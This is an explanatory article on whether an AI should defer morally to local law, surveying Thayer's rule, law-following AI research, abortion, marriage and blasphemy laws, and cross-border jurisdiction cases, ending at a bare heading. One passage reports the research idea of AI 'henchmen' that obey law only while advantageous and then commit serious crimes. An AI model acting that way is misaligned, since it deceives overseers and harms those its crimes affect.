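# Whose law should an AI defer to? Conflicting jurisdictions and undemocratic regimes

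## What would it mean for an AI to defer to enacted law?

Deference to enacted law is one proposal for how an artificial intelligence (AI) system should answer moral questions on which people deeply disagree. Enacted law means the rules that a legislature makes or authorizes others to make. Under the proposal, the system treats the existence of such a rule as a reason to favor one moral answer over another, much as some judges uphold statutes they think mistaken. The idea draws on American constitutional law and is closely related to newer research on AI systems that obey the law. Part of its appeal is that statutes come from a public process. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, object that most AI systems instead learn to follow policies that companies wrote for themselves, with little input from the public.

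Suppose three people ask the same chatbot, "Is abortion wrong?" One lives in Texas, where performing an abortion is a felony unless the pregnancy endangers the woman's life or a major bodily function. Another lives in France, where a woman can end a pregnancy on request up to the fourteenth week and the constitution has guaranteed that freedom since 2024. The third lives in El Salvador, which bans abortion without exception.

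Without deference, all three would probably read much the same answer. Anthropic has published a document setting out the values it wants its Claude models to have. An article on Lawfare, a legal analysis site, describes the document as prescribing a professional reserve on contested political and social questions. A model trained this way would explain the arguments about the moral status of the fetus and the woman's claim over her own body, and leave the reader to decide.

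An AI that deferred to enacted law would lean toward the local law's view of abortion. It would tell a user in Texas that there is good reason to think abortion wrong outside a medical emergency. It would tell a user in France that ending a pregnancy in the early months is a choice a woman may rightly make. In El Salvador, it would have to say that abortion is wrong even when the woman will otherwise die, unless some limit on deference prevented this. A Texan who asked again in Paris would get a different moral answer solely because of the change in location.

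The French case is also hard to interpret because a parliament may legalize something for different reasons. Its members may think it harmless, think it wrong but none of the state's business, or expect a ban to push women toward unsafe procedures. Because all of these reasons produce the same statute, an AI that defers to a permissive law can't tell from the text alone how much moral approval to infer. The most it can safely conclude is that the legislature left the decision to the individual.

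### Four things an AI can do with a law

Moral deference is easy to confuse with three other things an AI can do with a law.

An AI reports the law when a woman in Houston asks whether she can get an abortion there and it tells her that Texas forbids abortion outside a medical emergency. It complies with the law when, handling orders for a Texas pharmacy, it refuses to send out abortion pills because the state prohibits supplying them. It withholds content when it declines to write a satirical sketch about the Prophet Muhammad for a user in Pakistan because that country punishes blasphemy. It defers morally when a user in El Salvador asks whether abortion is wrong and it counts the country's ban itself as a reason to answer yes.

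An argument for one of these need not support another. Accurate reporting helps the user no matter who made the law. People living under a military junta, for example, need to know the curfew hours. Compliance can be justified by the harm that lawbreaking does to others, by the liability of the user or the company, or by the need for coordination, as when drivers all keep to the same side of the road. A developer may withhold the sketch because a regulator could otherwise fine the company or block its service, but the regulator's power to do so has no bearing on whether the sketch is wrong. An argument for moral deference must also show that a legislature's vote bears on what is right, or at least on what an AI should tell people is right.

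The four can also be separated within a single conversation. The pharmacy's AI could refuse to send the pills and, when the pharmacist asks, call the ban unjust. A chatbot could decline to write the sketch and still say that the blasphemy law is the reason. Deference goes beyond what the law requires. The Texas ban governs what people do and does not oblige a chatbot, or anybody else, to call abortion wrong, so an AI could obey every statute while disagreeing with all of them.

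### Thayer's rule

Moral deference is modeled on a doctrine about courts. American judges can refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with the Constitution, and lawyers have long argued over how sure a judge must be before doing so. The Harvard law professor James Bradley Thayer made the best-known case for restraint in *The Origin and Scope of the American Doctrine of Constitutional Law* (1893). He wrote that a court may disregard a statute only when the lawmakers' mistake is "so clear that it is not open to rational question."

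A judge who concludes that the constitution forbids a statute would therefore still have to ask whether a reasonable legislator could have thought otherwise. If so, the statute stands. Law & Liberty's *Judicial Review as Moral Hazard for Legislators and Citizens* retells an illustration that Thayer took from the judge Thomas Cooley. A legislator votes against a bill because he believes it unconstitutional. The bill passes anyway, and he later becomes a judge. When the statute comes before him, he may have a duty to uphold it even though he still believes it unconstitutional.

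Thayer's reasons start from the division of labor between courts and legislatures. A legislature can't pass a bill without first judging that the constitution allows it, and American constitutions entrust it with that judgment. Thayer thought courts owed respect to a body with so large a responsibility. He also held that constitutions often admit more than one reading, and that lawmakers may then choose any rational one. He closes his essay by arguing that if courts stand ready to save the public from bad statutes, legislators and voters stop taking care. Law & Liberty compares this to insurance, which may lead some drivers to take more risks because they no longer bear the full cost of a crash.

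Thayer also appealed to tradition. As Webb (2024) points out in *The Lost History of Judicial Restraint*, he presented the parts of his rule (a presumption that statutes are constitutional, a requirement of clear error, and a standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt) as long-standing American legal practice. No comparable tradition of restraint exists for machines, so the case for applying his rule to an AI has to rest on the other reasons.

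Thayer's rule can be applied to AI by putting the AI in the judge's place and a contested moral question in the place of the disputed constitutional text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) draws an analogy between judges and AI models, and Kolt and colleagues note that both have to apply broad principles to situations that nobody foresaw. Faced with "Is abortion wrong?", a Thayerian AI would first work out the answer it would give if no legislature had addressed the question. It would then look for a relevant statute and defer to it, even over its own answer, unless no reasonable person could hold the moral view behind it. A milder version would treat the statute as one consideration among several, which a strong enough opposing argument could outweigh.

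The threshold matters a great deal in the case of El Salvador, because an AI would have to decide whether reasonable people can support an abortion ban that applies even when the woman will otherwise die. Some religious traditions defend something close to it, and many people find it monstrous. Thayer's test requires only that a view be rational, so an AI that applied it strictly might well defer here too.

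The analogy is weaker than it first appears. Thayer's legislature had already considered the question that later came before the court, whether the constitution permits the statute, but the Texas legislature voted on what the state should punish. Its members may have been thinking about the moral status of the fetus, but also about enforcement, party discipline and the next election, so an AI that treats their vote as a verdict on morality reads too much into it.

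The stakes also differ. A judge who strikes down a statute takes a decision away from the people who won the vote. When a chatbot criticizes a statute, the law stays in force, and a Texan who reads the criticism can ignore it. The Thayerian's best answer is that a single model talks with a great many voters. If it pressed one side of the abortion debate on all of them, it could shift the opinion that the next legislature depends on, though nobody elected it to do so. That worry is serious, but it supports reserve at least as well as it supports deference. An AI that declines to take sides avoids the same danger without having to endorse the Texas view in Houston and the French view in Paris.

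The record of Thayer's rule in the courts is discouraging too. Moyn and Stern (2025), in *To Save Democracy from Juristocracy*, trace the rule from Thayer's admirers, including Justices Oliver Wendell Holmes and Felix Frankfurter, to the deferential review that the Supreme Court adopted as its default in the 1930s. They conclude that the rule failed because it relied on judges to restrain themselves, and judges professed to follow it but dropped it when it got in their way. An AI that decides which statutes are beyond rational defense would have the same latitude. Unlike with a judge, though, developers and outsiders can at least test a model on thousands of cases to see whether it applies the threshold evenly.

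Moyn and Stern note that the cases that provoked Thayer were attacks on the power of Congress, and that he was much more tolerant of courts that struck down state laws, though he wavered on this. So even within his own country, Thayer did not think every legislature had the same claim to deference, which bears directly on the Texan's question. He also had a democratic motive, believing that a mass electorate would make mistakes but learn from them better than any governing elite, and whether his argument holds without an electorate is a separate question.

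### Law-following AI and legal alignment

The researchers who have done most to connect AI design with law are mainly interested in compliance. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) discuss AI agents, which they define as systems that can do anything on a computer that a human expert can, such as sending messages, making purchases or writing software. They want these agents to be loyal to the people who instruct them but to refuse illegal actions, and they want the law to place duties on the agents directly without giving them any rights.

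They contrast law-following agents with what they call AI henchmen, which obey the law only when obedience is advantageous. The early text of *Law-Following AI* gives the example of a drug smuggler who drives within the speed limit so that the police have no reason to stop the car. Such a henchman might look law-abiding for months and then commit a serious crime once the odds favored it. The authors think the case for law-following agents is strongest in government, where an agent willing to carry out unlawful orders could do the most damage and where officials are often immune from lawsuits.

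*Law-Following AI* gives priority to the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), rather than asking for obedience to every law. It expresses uncertainty about the rest and would let an agent run some risk of acting illegally. An abortion ban is hard to place on that list. In Texas it is criminal law with heavy penalties, but it is unlike the near-universal prohibitions on murder, theft and fraud that make "follow the criminal law" sound uncontroversial.

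Legal alignment is the wider research field. Kolt and colleagues define it as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods, and they divide the work into three strands:

- using the content of law as a target, so that an AI marketing a product makes no fraudulent claims and an AI building a website respects copyright, whether or not those laws formally apply to machines
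- borrowing methods of legal interpretation, such as reasoning from precedent, to help an AI apply vague instructions to new situations
- taking legal structures as a blueprint, for example the rules that limit what an employee may do on an employer's behalf

Thayer's rule would fit best in the second strand, because it is a method for deciding when to override someone else's judgment. Researchers in the field don't claim that law answers every moral question. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", a minimum that other approaches to AI ethics can build on. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, also grant that law is not a complete guide to moral behavior.

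The *Proceedings* report gives four reasons for preferring law to a list of moral principles: democratically enacted law is legitimate, people can find it in a small set of authoritative texts, it is relatively precise, and courts can resolve disputes about its meaning. Most of these are good reasons to use law as a rulebook for conduct, but only legitimacy could plausibly justify deferring to it on moral questions, and even legitimacy supports that only weakly. A tax code is precise, authoritative and open to appeal, but people don't consult it to find out what fairness requires. Kolt and colleagues observe that people who can't agree on whether an act is right can often still use a legal process to settle whether it is lawful. On that account, part of law's value is that it lets people live together while they continue to disagree about morality, and an AI that took a statute as the moral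 answer would be treating that disagreement as settled when the law had not settled it.

Both proposals leave two questions open, and both are harder to answer for moral deference. The first is which jurisdiction's law counts. Kolt and colleagues list the location of the user, the developer, the servers and the people affected as possible answers, but don't choose among them. A company subject to several countries' laws can sometimes follow the strictest, but an AI can't tell one user both that abortion is wrong and that it is a woman's rightful choice. The second is what to do when nobody elected the lawmaker. Kolt and colleagues base the legitimacy of law on how democratic societies make it, and O'Keefe and colleagues also appeal to democratically enacted laws. But China requires generative AI to reflect "socialist core values" without the backing of a freely elected legislature.

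## How do laws on abortion, blasphemy and same-sex marriage differ, and which of them restrict speech?

An AI that deferred to local law would have to change its moral answers at many borders. Some countries allow abortion on request in early pregnancy, some ban it without exception, and others fall in between. Most countries do not let same-sex couples marry, and 65 treat sex between them as a crime. Blasphemy is legal in about half the world, and elsewhere the penalties range from a fine to death. Some of these laws restrict what people do and others restrict what they say, which matters a great deal for a chatbot because it mostly produces words.

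### Abortion

The Center for Reproductive Rights, which campaigns for legal abortion, keeps a map called *World's Abortion Laws*. In May 2026 the map sorted the world's countries and territories as follows.

| When abortion is legal | Countries and territories |
|---|---|
| On request, most often up to 12 weeks | 77 |
| On broad social or economic grounds | 12 |
| To protect the woman's health | 47 |
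| Only to save her life | 44 |
| Never | 21 |
| Depends on the state | 2 (Mexico and the United States) |

Focus 2030, which tracks progress on development goals, gives the same figures for the top two rows in 2026 but tells readers to treat them carefully. The middle rows are the hardest to interpret. Of the 47 countries that allow abortion for health reasons, 25 explicitly include mental health, so a woman's access may depend on how broadly her doctor interprets "health". The Center counts more than 60 countries that have loosened their abortion laws over the past thirty years and only four that have tightened them: the United States, Nicaragua, El Salvador and Poland.

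In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects a right to abortion. It overruled *Roe* in June 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, holding that the Constitution contains no such right. This left each state free to ban, limit or protect abortion, though Congress could still pass a law for the whole country.

In February 2026, Ms. Magazine (2026) counted 13 states with total bans and another 28 that ban abortion after some point in pregnancy, leaving nine with neither. The *Policy Tracker* from KFF, a health policy research organization, also listed 13 bans on April 1, 2026, but only seven further states, because it counted limits between six and 12 weeks. In November 2026, an ABC News tally published in The Pulse of NH's *Missouri voters reject anti-abortion rights amendment, reaffirming 'reproductive freedom'* (2026) listed 13 states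 where nearly all abortions had stopped and four with six-week bans. The count of 13 is therefore fairly reliable, but the size of the second group depends on how early in pregnancy a limit must apply to be counted as a ban.

Even the 13 states that ban abortion have different laws. KFF found that nearly all the bans and early limits have exceptions, which fall into four general kinds: to prevent the woman's death, to protect her health, after rape or incest, and when the fetus has a lethal anomaly. Almost every state with a health exception limits it to physical health. Two states that ban abortion can therefore differ on whether a woman who became pregnant through rape may have one, and an AI that deferred to state law would have to treat her case differently in each.

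State law can also change quickly. When *Roe* fell, Missouri banned most abortions under a trigger law, a statute written in advance for that event. In 2024 about 52 percent of voters approved a state constitutional right to reproductive freedom, and clinics resumed abortions in 2025 after a court decision. The legislature then put a new ban on the ballot, and voters rejected it in November 2026. Abortion therefore remains legal there until the fetus could survive outside the womb, with restrictions on how doctors perform it, according to KJZZ's *Missourians reject ballot proposal that would have re-imposed an abortion ban* (2026). An AI that deferred to state law would have told a woman in St. Louis in 2023 that there was good reason to think most abortions wrong, and would have stopped saying so two years later.

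The Missouri campaign also shows that a vote can be poor evidence of moral opinion. The proposal combined the abortion ban with a ban on gender-affirming treatment for minors, and KJZZ reports that many advertisements for it did not mention abortion. A Republican official who defended the strategy thought Missourians were split about evenly on abortion but four to one on the treatments. If the measure had passed, an AI could not have inferred from the result that most Missourians opposed abortion.

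Virginia voted on the same day to protect reproductive freedom in its constitution. Potomac Local's *How local voters decided the constitutional amendments* (2026) put the unofficial yes vote at 61 to 62 percent, with most precincts reporting.

Some US states that allow abortion have passed shield laws. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organization that supports abortion rights, describes these as statutes and executive orders that protect clinicians, patients and helpers from investigations and prosecutions by other states. For example, New York's shield law protects a clinician in New York who holds a video appointment with a woman in Texas. The two states take opposite legal positions on that appointment, and courts have not settled how far each state's law reaches.

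### Same-sex marriage

On June 1, 2026, GZERO Media (2026) counted 38 countries that allow same-sex marriage and nearly 100 that ban it. Later that month, Nepal's Supreme Court ordered the government to give same-sex couples equal marriage rights. GCN's *Nepal Supreme Court delivers landmark ruling in favour of same-sex marriage* calls Nepal the 40th country to recognize such marriages, though adding it to GZERO's list makes 39. Counts can differ by one or two when a court announces a right before officials put it into practice. Nepal had registered some same-sex couples since 2023 under an interim order, but those registrations were provisional and lacked the full protections of marriage (Samson, 2026, *Nepal becomes 1st country in South Asia to legalize same-sex marriage*).

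A country that doesn't allow same-sex marriages can still recognize those performed abroad. According to ILGA World's *Pride Month* (2026), an update from an international federation of LGBTI organizations, the European Union's Court of Justice has ruled that member states must recognize same-sex marriages performed elsewhere. Two men who can't marry in Warsaw can therefore marry in Berlin, and Poland must recognize their marriage. If someone in Warsaw asked an AI whether that marriage is morally legitimate, the AI could find support in Polish law for either answer.

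The same update counts 65 United Nations member states that criminalize consensual same-sex acts. The total rose in 2025 for the first time in almost a decade, after Burkina Faso passed its first such law and Trinidad and Tobago reversed a ruling that had struck down its own. GCN's *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew for first time*, citing ILGA's figures for 2025, reports that seven countries prescribe the death penalty and that the legal position is unclear in five more.

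Same-sex couples can marry everywhere in the United States because of *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which the Supreme Court decided on June 26, 2015. Washington Blade's *11 years after Obergefell, marriage equality remains under scrutiny* (2026) recounts that James Obergefell and his partner, John Arthur, who was dying of ALS, flew to Maryland in a medically equipped plane to marry because they couldn't do so in Ohio. After Arthur died, Ohio refused to name Obergefell as the surviving spouse on the death certificate. The Supreme Court held that states must let same-sex couples marry and must recognize same-sex marriages from other states.

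The ruling stopped states from enforcing their bans on same-sex marriage but did not repeal them. Rubin (2025), in *Here's where same-sex marriage would be banned without Obergefell*, found that as of June 23, 2025, 24 states had a ban in both statute and constitution, three only in the constitution and five only in statute. All 32 could revive their bans if the Court overruled *Obergefell*. Virginia has since removed its constitutional ban, which voters had adopted twenty years earlier. About 56 percent of voters approved the removal in November 2026, Sugg (2026) reports in *Virginia votes to officially remove same-sex marriage ban from state constitution*.

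The Respect for Marriage Act of 2022 would preserve some protection for same-sex couples if the Court overturned *Obergefell*. It requires the federal government to recognize any marriage that was valid where the couple married, and it requires states to recognize one another's marriages regardless of the spouses' sex or race. It does not require any state to issue a marriage license. Without *Obergefell*, Ohio could refuse to marry a couple like Obergefell and Arthur, but it would have to recognize their Maryland marriage. The Court has so far shown little interest in overturning the ruling. In November 2025 it declined to hear an appeal from Kim Davis, a former Kentucky county clerk who had refused to issue licenses to same-sex couples. The Advocate's *Marriage equality turns 11 as conservatives renew their attacks on the fabric* (2026) describes this as a failed bid to overturn the ruling,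 although the Court does not endorse either side when it declines a case.

Dormant bans create a problem for moral deference. Texas legislators and voters both approved a ban on same-sex marriage, and neither has withdrawn it, but a federal court made such marriages legal there. An AI that defers to law because a legislature chose it would seem to have to defer to the ban. An AI that defers only to law in force has to follow a rule that judges imposed over the legislature's objection, which Thayer wanted judges to avoid except in the clearest cases. The same problem arises with abortion in Mexico. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that states can't criminalize abortion absolutely, but only about 40 percent of Mexican states now comply, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights.

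### Blasphemy

The most useful counts of blasphemy laws come from the US Commission on International Religious Freedom (USCIRF), a government body. USCIRF defines blasphemy as insulting God or sacred things, or showing contempt or a lack of reverence for them. Baptist News Global reports that the commission's list of countries with such laws grew from 84 in 2020 to 95 in 2023. Some or all of the increase may come from a more thorough search that found older laws.

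In 2023, 95 countries had blasphemy laws, according to Baptist Standard's *Commission identifies 95 countries with blasphemy laws*. Of these, 28 were in the Asia-Pacific region, 20 in sub-Saharan Africa, 18 in the Middle East and North Africa, 16 in Europe and 13 in the Americas. Five allow the death penalty for blasphemy: Brunei, Iran, Mauritania, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

Many blasphemy laws are rarely enforced. For the years 2014 to 2018, USCIRF (2020) identified 732 cases in 41 countries, fewer than half of the 84 on its list at the time. An AI that withheld every irreverent joke in all 95 countries would be stricter than the police in many of them. It would also need some way to tell which statutes prosecutors still use, because it couldn't learn this from their wording.

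### Laws against conduct and laws against speech

An abortion ban forbids conduct, so a chatbot can criticize it without breaking it. Marriage laws constrain a chatbot even less, because a state that refuses to marry two women denies them a legal status but doesn't punish anyone unless it also criminalizes their relationship.

Blasphemy laws cover the chatbot's own output because the offense consists of saying something. Section 295-C of Pakistan's Penal Code applies to anyone who defiles the name of the Prophet Muhammad "by words, either spoken or written", including by "innuendo, or insinuation". The satirical sketch from the previous section would fall within that wording, and a skeptical biography might too. Text on a screen is enough for a conviction, as in 2017, when a Pakistani court sentenced Taimoor Raza to death for comments on Facebook.

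Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 restricts both conduct and speech. It punishes same-sex acts, in some cases with death, and promoting homosexuality with up to twenty years in prison. Promotion includes knowingly publishing or distributing material "promoting or encouraging homosexuality", and the Act specifically mentions computers and the internet. Uganda's Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2024 (GZERO Media, *Graphic Truth*, 2025) but struck out a few provisions. It is hard for a chatbot to determine what counts as promotion, which might include directions to a gay bar or a philosophical essay concluding that same-sex relationships are morally fine.

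Similar laws are spreading. Jordan and Kyrgyzstan, like Uganda, adopted provisions against promoting homosexuality between January 2023 and April 2024, according to ILGA World's *Laws on Us*. ILGA World's 2026 update reports that Kazakhstan and Belarus banned sharing information about "non-traditional sexual orientations" in the year to June 2026. Its earlier *Pride Month* update reports that Peru's Congress approved a prison sentence for anyone who exposes young people to content on sexual diversity. At least 63 countries limit expression on LGBTQ+ matters, according to GCN.

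The countries that restrict speech about a practice are not always the ones that criminalize it. Same-sex relationships have been legal in Kazakhstan since the 1990s, but a website that speaks well of them breaks the law. Texas takes nearly the opposite approach to abortion. A doctor who performs one risks prison, while an author can safely publish a book in favor of it. A chatbot can therefore speak more freely about abortion in Texas than about same-sex relationships in Kazakhstan.

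American abortion law has begun to restrict speech as well. In 2026 South Dakota made it a felony to "advertise, distribute or sell" abortion pills (PBS 2026), and both chambers of Mississippi's legislature had passed similar measures. Of those three acts, only advertising is speech. A chatbot that names a clinic in answer to a direct question is probably not advertising, but one that displays a sponsored link to a pill supplier might be. According to the Guttmacher Institute's *State Policy Trends 2025 Full-Year Analysis*, such laws are part of a wider shift. Opponents of abortion in state politics spent two years mainly on banning it, then turned in 2025 to closing off the remaining ways of getting one, including the sources from which young people learn about reproductive care.

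The US Constitution limits how far states can restrict speech about abortion. In *Bigelow v. Virginia* (1975), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Virginia newspaper editor who had printed an advertisement for an abortion service in New York, where abortion was legal. Advertisements that propose an illegal transaction have weaker protection, and South Dakota would presumably describe an offer to mail abortion pills into the state that way. General information about where abortion is legal is much better protected.

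Speech laws also make it harder to obey a law without appearing to agree with it. In Uganda, an AI may be unable to both obey the law and give its honest view, because saying that homosexuality is morally acceptable could itself be an offense. If the AI stays silent, the user may take its silence for agreement, so a developer that meant only to comply with the law could end up with a model that appears to defer to it morally.

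At least one government has already used restrictions on speech against AI output. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked access to some posts by Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after the authorities complained that it had insulted President Erdoğan, the country's founder Atatürk and religious values. The order did not convict anyone. Prosecution would be harder, because criminal statutes generally apply to people and companies. Uganda's clause on publishing requires that the offender act "knowingly", and a prosecutor would struggle to show that a developer knew of one reply among millions. A user who copies the reply onto social media is easier to charge. In Pakistan, therefore, the most serious danger for a chatbot's designers to consider may be the danger to the user who asked for the sketch.

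### Who made these laws

Few of these laws came about simply through an elected assembly voting on a bill. Ireland changed its position on all three subjects through referendums. Voters approved same-sex marriage in May 2015 (about 62 percent in favor), removed a constitutional ban on abortion in May 2018 (about 66 percent), and took the offense of blasphemy out of the constitution in October 2018 (about 65 percent). Parliament still had to write the details. The abortion vote, for instance, only gave it the power to legislate, and the 12-week limit for abortion on request comes from a statute it passed in December 2018.

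Taiwan's judges and voters disagreed about same-sex marriage. In May 2017 the Constitutional Court ruled that the marriage law was unconstitutional because it excluded same-sex couples, and gave the legislature two years to act. In November 2018 about 72 percent of voters supported a referendum proposal to restrict marriage in the Civil Code to a man and a woman. The legislature satisfied both, at least formally, by leaving the Civil Code alone and passing a separate act that has let same-sex couples marry since May 2019. An AI looking for Taiwan's view of same-sex marriage would get a different answer from the voters than from the court or the legislature.

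Pakistan's harshest blasphemy clauses date from the rule of General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who seized power in 1977. In 1982 he decreed life imprisonment for desecrating the Quran. Section 295-C, on insulting the Prophet, was passed in 1986 by a parliament elected the year before in a vote from which Zia had excluded political parties. In 1990, after Zia's death, the Federal Shariat Court removed the option of life imprisonment under Section 295-C and made death the only permissible sentence, although the printed text still lists both. Civilian governments have since kept the clause.

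Uganda's parliament first passed the Anti-Homosexuality Act almost unanimously in March 2023. President Yoweri Museveni sent it back for changes, and in May parliament passed a revised version, which he signed. On paper, the Act followed ordinary legislative procedure more closely than any other national law discussed here, though whether Ugandan elections are fair is a separate question.

The table below sets these laws beside several of the American ones.

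| Law | Who made it | Conduct or speech |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, same-sex marriage (2015) | Voters by referendum, then parliament | Neither: grants a legal status |
| Ireland, abortion (2018) | Voters by referendum, then parliament | Conduct |
| Ireland, end of the blasphemy offense (2018 vote) | Voters by referendum, then parliament | Speech: lifts a restriction |
| Taiwan, same-sex marriage (2019) | Legislature, under a court order and after a hostile referendum | Neither: grants a legal status |
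| Pakistan, desecrating the Quran (1982) | Military ruler by decree | Mostly conduct |
| Pakistan, insulting the Prophet (1986) | Parliament chosen in an election without parties; a court later made death mandatory | Speech |
| Uganda, Anti-Homosexuality Act (2023) | Parliament and president | Both |
| US, same-sex marriage (2015) | Supreme Court, over state bans | Neither: grants a legal status |
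| Missouri, reproductive freedom (2024) | Voters by referendum, against the legislature's later wishes | Conduct |
| South Dakota, abortion pills (2026) | State legislature and governor | Both |

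## Which jurisdiction's law applies when user, developer and server are in different places?

When a couple from Lyon marry in Rome and divorce in London, or a factory in one country poisons a river that flows into another, a judge has to decide which country's law applies. Lawyers call the rules for deciding this conflict of laws. The rules rely on connecting factors, which are facts that tie a case to one jurisdiction's law. The validity of a marriage usually depends on the law of the place where the wedding was held, and a dispute over land on the law of the place where the land lies. An AI that defers to enacted law needs connecting factors too, but the obvious candidates, the locations of the user, developer and server, are often in different jurisdictions.

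### How courts choose a law

A cross-border lawsuit can go through three stages. The court first decides whether it has jurisdiction, meaning the power to hear the case. If it does, it works out which law governs. That may be foreign law, so a judge in New York can decide a case under the law of Ontario. After the ruling, the winner may have to persuade a court elsewhere to enforce it if the loser's money is there.

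The connecting factor a court chooses can decide who wins. In 1892 the Supreme Court of Alabama decided the case of a railroad brakeman injured in Mississippi when a link between two cars broke. He lived in Alabama, worked for an Alabama railroad, and said its employees in Alabama should have caught the defect. He could have recovered damages under Alabama law but not under Mississippi law. He lost because the court applied the law of the state where he was injured.

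New York's highest court took a different approach in *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963). A New York couple drove a friend to Ontario for the weekend and crashed there. Ontario law barred passengers from suing a driver who had given them a free ride, but the court let the friend sue under New York law. The court reasoned that everyone in the car was a New Yorker and that Ontario had little stake in whether one of them compensated another. Most American states now similarly weigh a case's connections to each place. The European Union still starts with the law of the place where the damage occurred, with exceptions.

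Criminal courts, by contrast, apply only their own state's criminal law. A Texas judge trying a doctor applies Texas law or dismisses the case. The dispute is over how far that law reaches, and states commonly claim power over acts elsewhere that cause harm at home. Two states can therefore claim power over the same act, one to punish it and the other to protect it.

### The connecting factors proposed for AI

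Kolt and colleagues suggest six possible connecting factors for AI systems. All of them can fail.

| Connecting factor | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Where the system operates | A chatbot has no obvious place of operation, and an agent can act on websites in several countries within a minute. |
| Where the servers are | Cloud companies move work between data centers, so the governing law could change without anyone noticing. A developer could also rent servers wherever the law suits it. |
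| Where the developer is | One place's law, often California's, would govern users all over the world who have no vote there. |
| Where the deployer is (the business that offers the system to users) | A chain of clinics may operate in twenty states. Someone who uses the developer's own app has no separate deployer. |
| Where the user is | Users travel, and some hide their location. |
| Where the people affected are | The AI may not know who they are, and they may live in several places. |

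For a chatbot, the user's location seems the best of these to go by, since that is where someone reads the answer, but it is easy to get wrong. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a person's traffic through a computer somewhere else, so websites see that computer's address. A woman in Karachi can appear to be in Amsterdam, and she may have set up the VPN because of the law the AI is trying to apply. Phone carriers often route a roaming customer's data through the home network, so a French tourist in Houston may appear to be in France. Even a correct location doesn't show where a person lives or will act on the answer.

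When the subject is abortion, an AI can't choose the applicable law by looking at who is affected without first taking a side on the moral question it was consulting the law about. Louisiana's declared policy is that an unborn child is a legal person from the moment of conception, according to a federal appeals ruling quoted in Mother Jones' *A Right-Wing Court Just Moved to Choke Off Abortion by Mail* (2026). Suppose a woman from Louisiana travels to New York for an abortion. Louisiana has a strong claim to govern what happens if the fetus is a Louisiana resident with a life to protect, but a much weaker one if the woman, who has chosen the procedure, is the only person affected.

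Kolt and colleagues also ask who is authorized to determine the jurisdiction, and name legislators, courts, developers and users as candidates. Letting users choose would not be unusual, since businesses routinely choose the law that governs their contracts. But a contract binds only the people who signed it, so a user who picks the most permissive law available can't waive the rights of others whom the AI's actions might harm. Developers have an incentive to choose the law that is cheapest to follow, and each legislature can be expected to prefer its own law. Developers will have to decide first, because a model must answer users before any court has ruled, and courts and legislatures will correct them later.

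Kolt and colleagues suggest that a system could draw on live geolocation data, what it knows about the user or deployer, and agreements that name a governing law to determine which law applies. It could consult regularly updated databases of each jurisdiction's law at run time. Developers could also write rules for choosing a jurisdiction into the system prompt, the instructions given to a model before a conversation begins, and then test how accurately the model applies them. A database would help an AI keep track of the law in a state like Missouri, where abortion law has changed repeatedly in a few years, but it wouldn't help the AI decide whether Missouri was the right state to look up.

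### The first cross-border internet cases

Early disputes over websites involved several of the same factors. In 2000 two French groups, the anti-racism league LICRA and a union of Jewish students, sued Yahoo in Paris because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia for sale on its American auction site. French criminal law forbids exhibiting such objects in public. Yahoo argued that its servers were in the United States, that the auctions were aimed at Americans, and that it couldn't tell which visitors were French.

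The judge asked three experts about that last claim. They estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 percent of French visitors from their internet addresses, and close to 90 percent if it also asked people to declare their nationality. Yahoo was already showing French-language advertisements to visitors from France, which weakened its case. The judge ordered it to block access to the items from France or pay 100,000 francs a day.

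Yahoo soon barred most such items from its auctions everywhere. It also asked a federal court in California to declare the French order unenforceable, and won in 2001 on free speech grounds, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2006. France had shown that it could apply its law to a foreign website, but the dismissal left unsettled whether American courts would enforce such an order and let France collect the money.

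In *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002), the High Court of Australia applied the law of the place where people read an online article rather than the place where its server was. Joseph Gutnick, a Melbourne businessman, had sued the American publisher Dow Jones for defamation over an article in *Barron's Online*. Dow Jones argued for the law of New Jersey, where it had uploaded the article to servers. The court held that defamation happens where people read the words and the subject's reputation suffers, which in Gutnick's claim was the state of Victoria.

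Dow Jones had warned that publishers would have to check every article against the defamation law of every country in the world. The judges thought this unrealistic, because a publisher nearly always knows whom it is writing about and can work out where that person has a reputation. But an AI developer doesn't know in advance what or whom people will ask about.

Canada's Supreme Court went further in *Google v. Equustek* (2017), upholding an order that required Google to remove a distributor's websites from its search results worldwide. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, had accused the distributor, Datalink, of passing off Equustek's products as its own and then using Equustek's trade secrets to make a competing product. Datalink left the province and kept selling online in defiance of court orders. Google had already removed hundreds of Datalink's pages from google.ca,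 but Datalink moved the material to new addresses, and buyers abroad could still find it.

The Canadian judges reasoned that an order limited to Canada would achieve little because most of the sales were made abroad. They allowed Google to ask for a change if it could show that obeying the order would break another country's law. Google then got an American court to block enforcement in the United States, but a judge in British Columbia declined to change the order because the American ruling did not make it illegal for Google to comply. One country's law can therefore determine what people in other countries see, even when courts there object.

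The European Union's Court of Justice was more cautious in *Google v CNIL* (2019). EU law lets people ask a search engine to remove certain links from search results for their name. According to *Google v CNIL*, a case summary from the London barristers' chambers 5RB, the French data protection authority, CNIL, told Google to remove such links on all its domain names. Google refused, and CNIL fined it 100,000 euros.

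The judges sided mostly with Google. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment in Case C-507/17* (2019), Google had to remove the links from its versions for all EU member states, but not from every version worldwide. It also had to discourage people inside the EU from reaching the links through a foreign version. The ruling still leaves some room for wider orders. *Google v. CNIL*, an article in the journal *European Papers*, argues that the court accepted global removal as legitimate even though EU law does not require it. Days after the Google ruling, the same court held that EU law didn't stop Austrian judges from ordering Facebook to remove defamatory posts worldwide.

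### Geo-blocking

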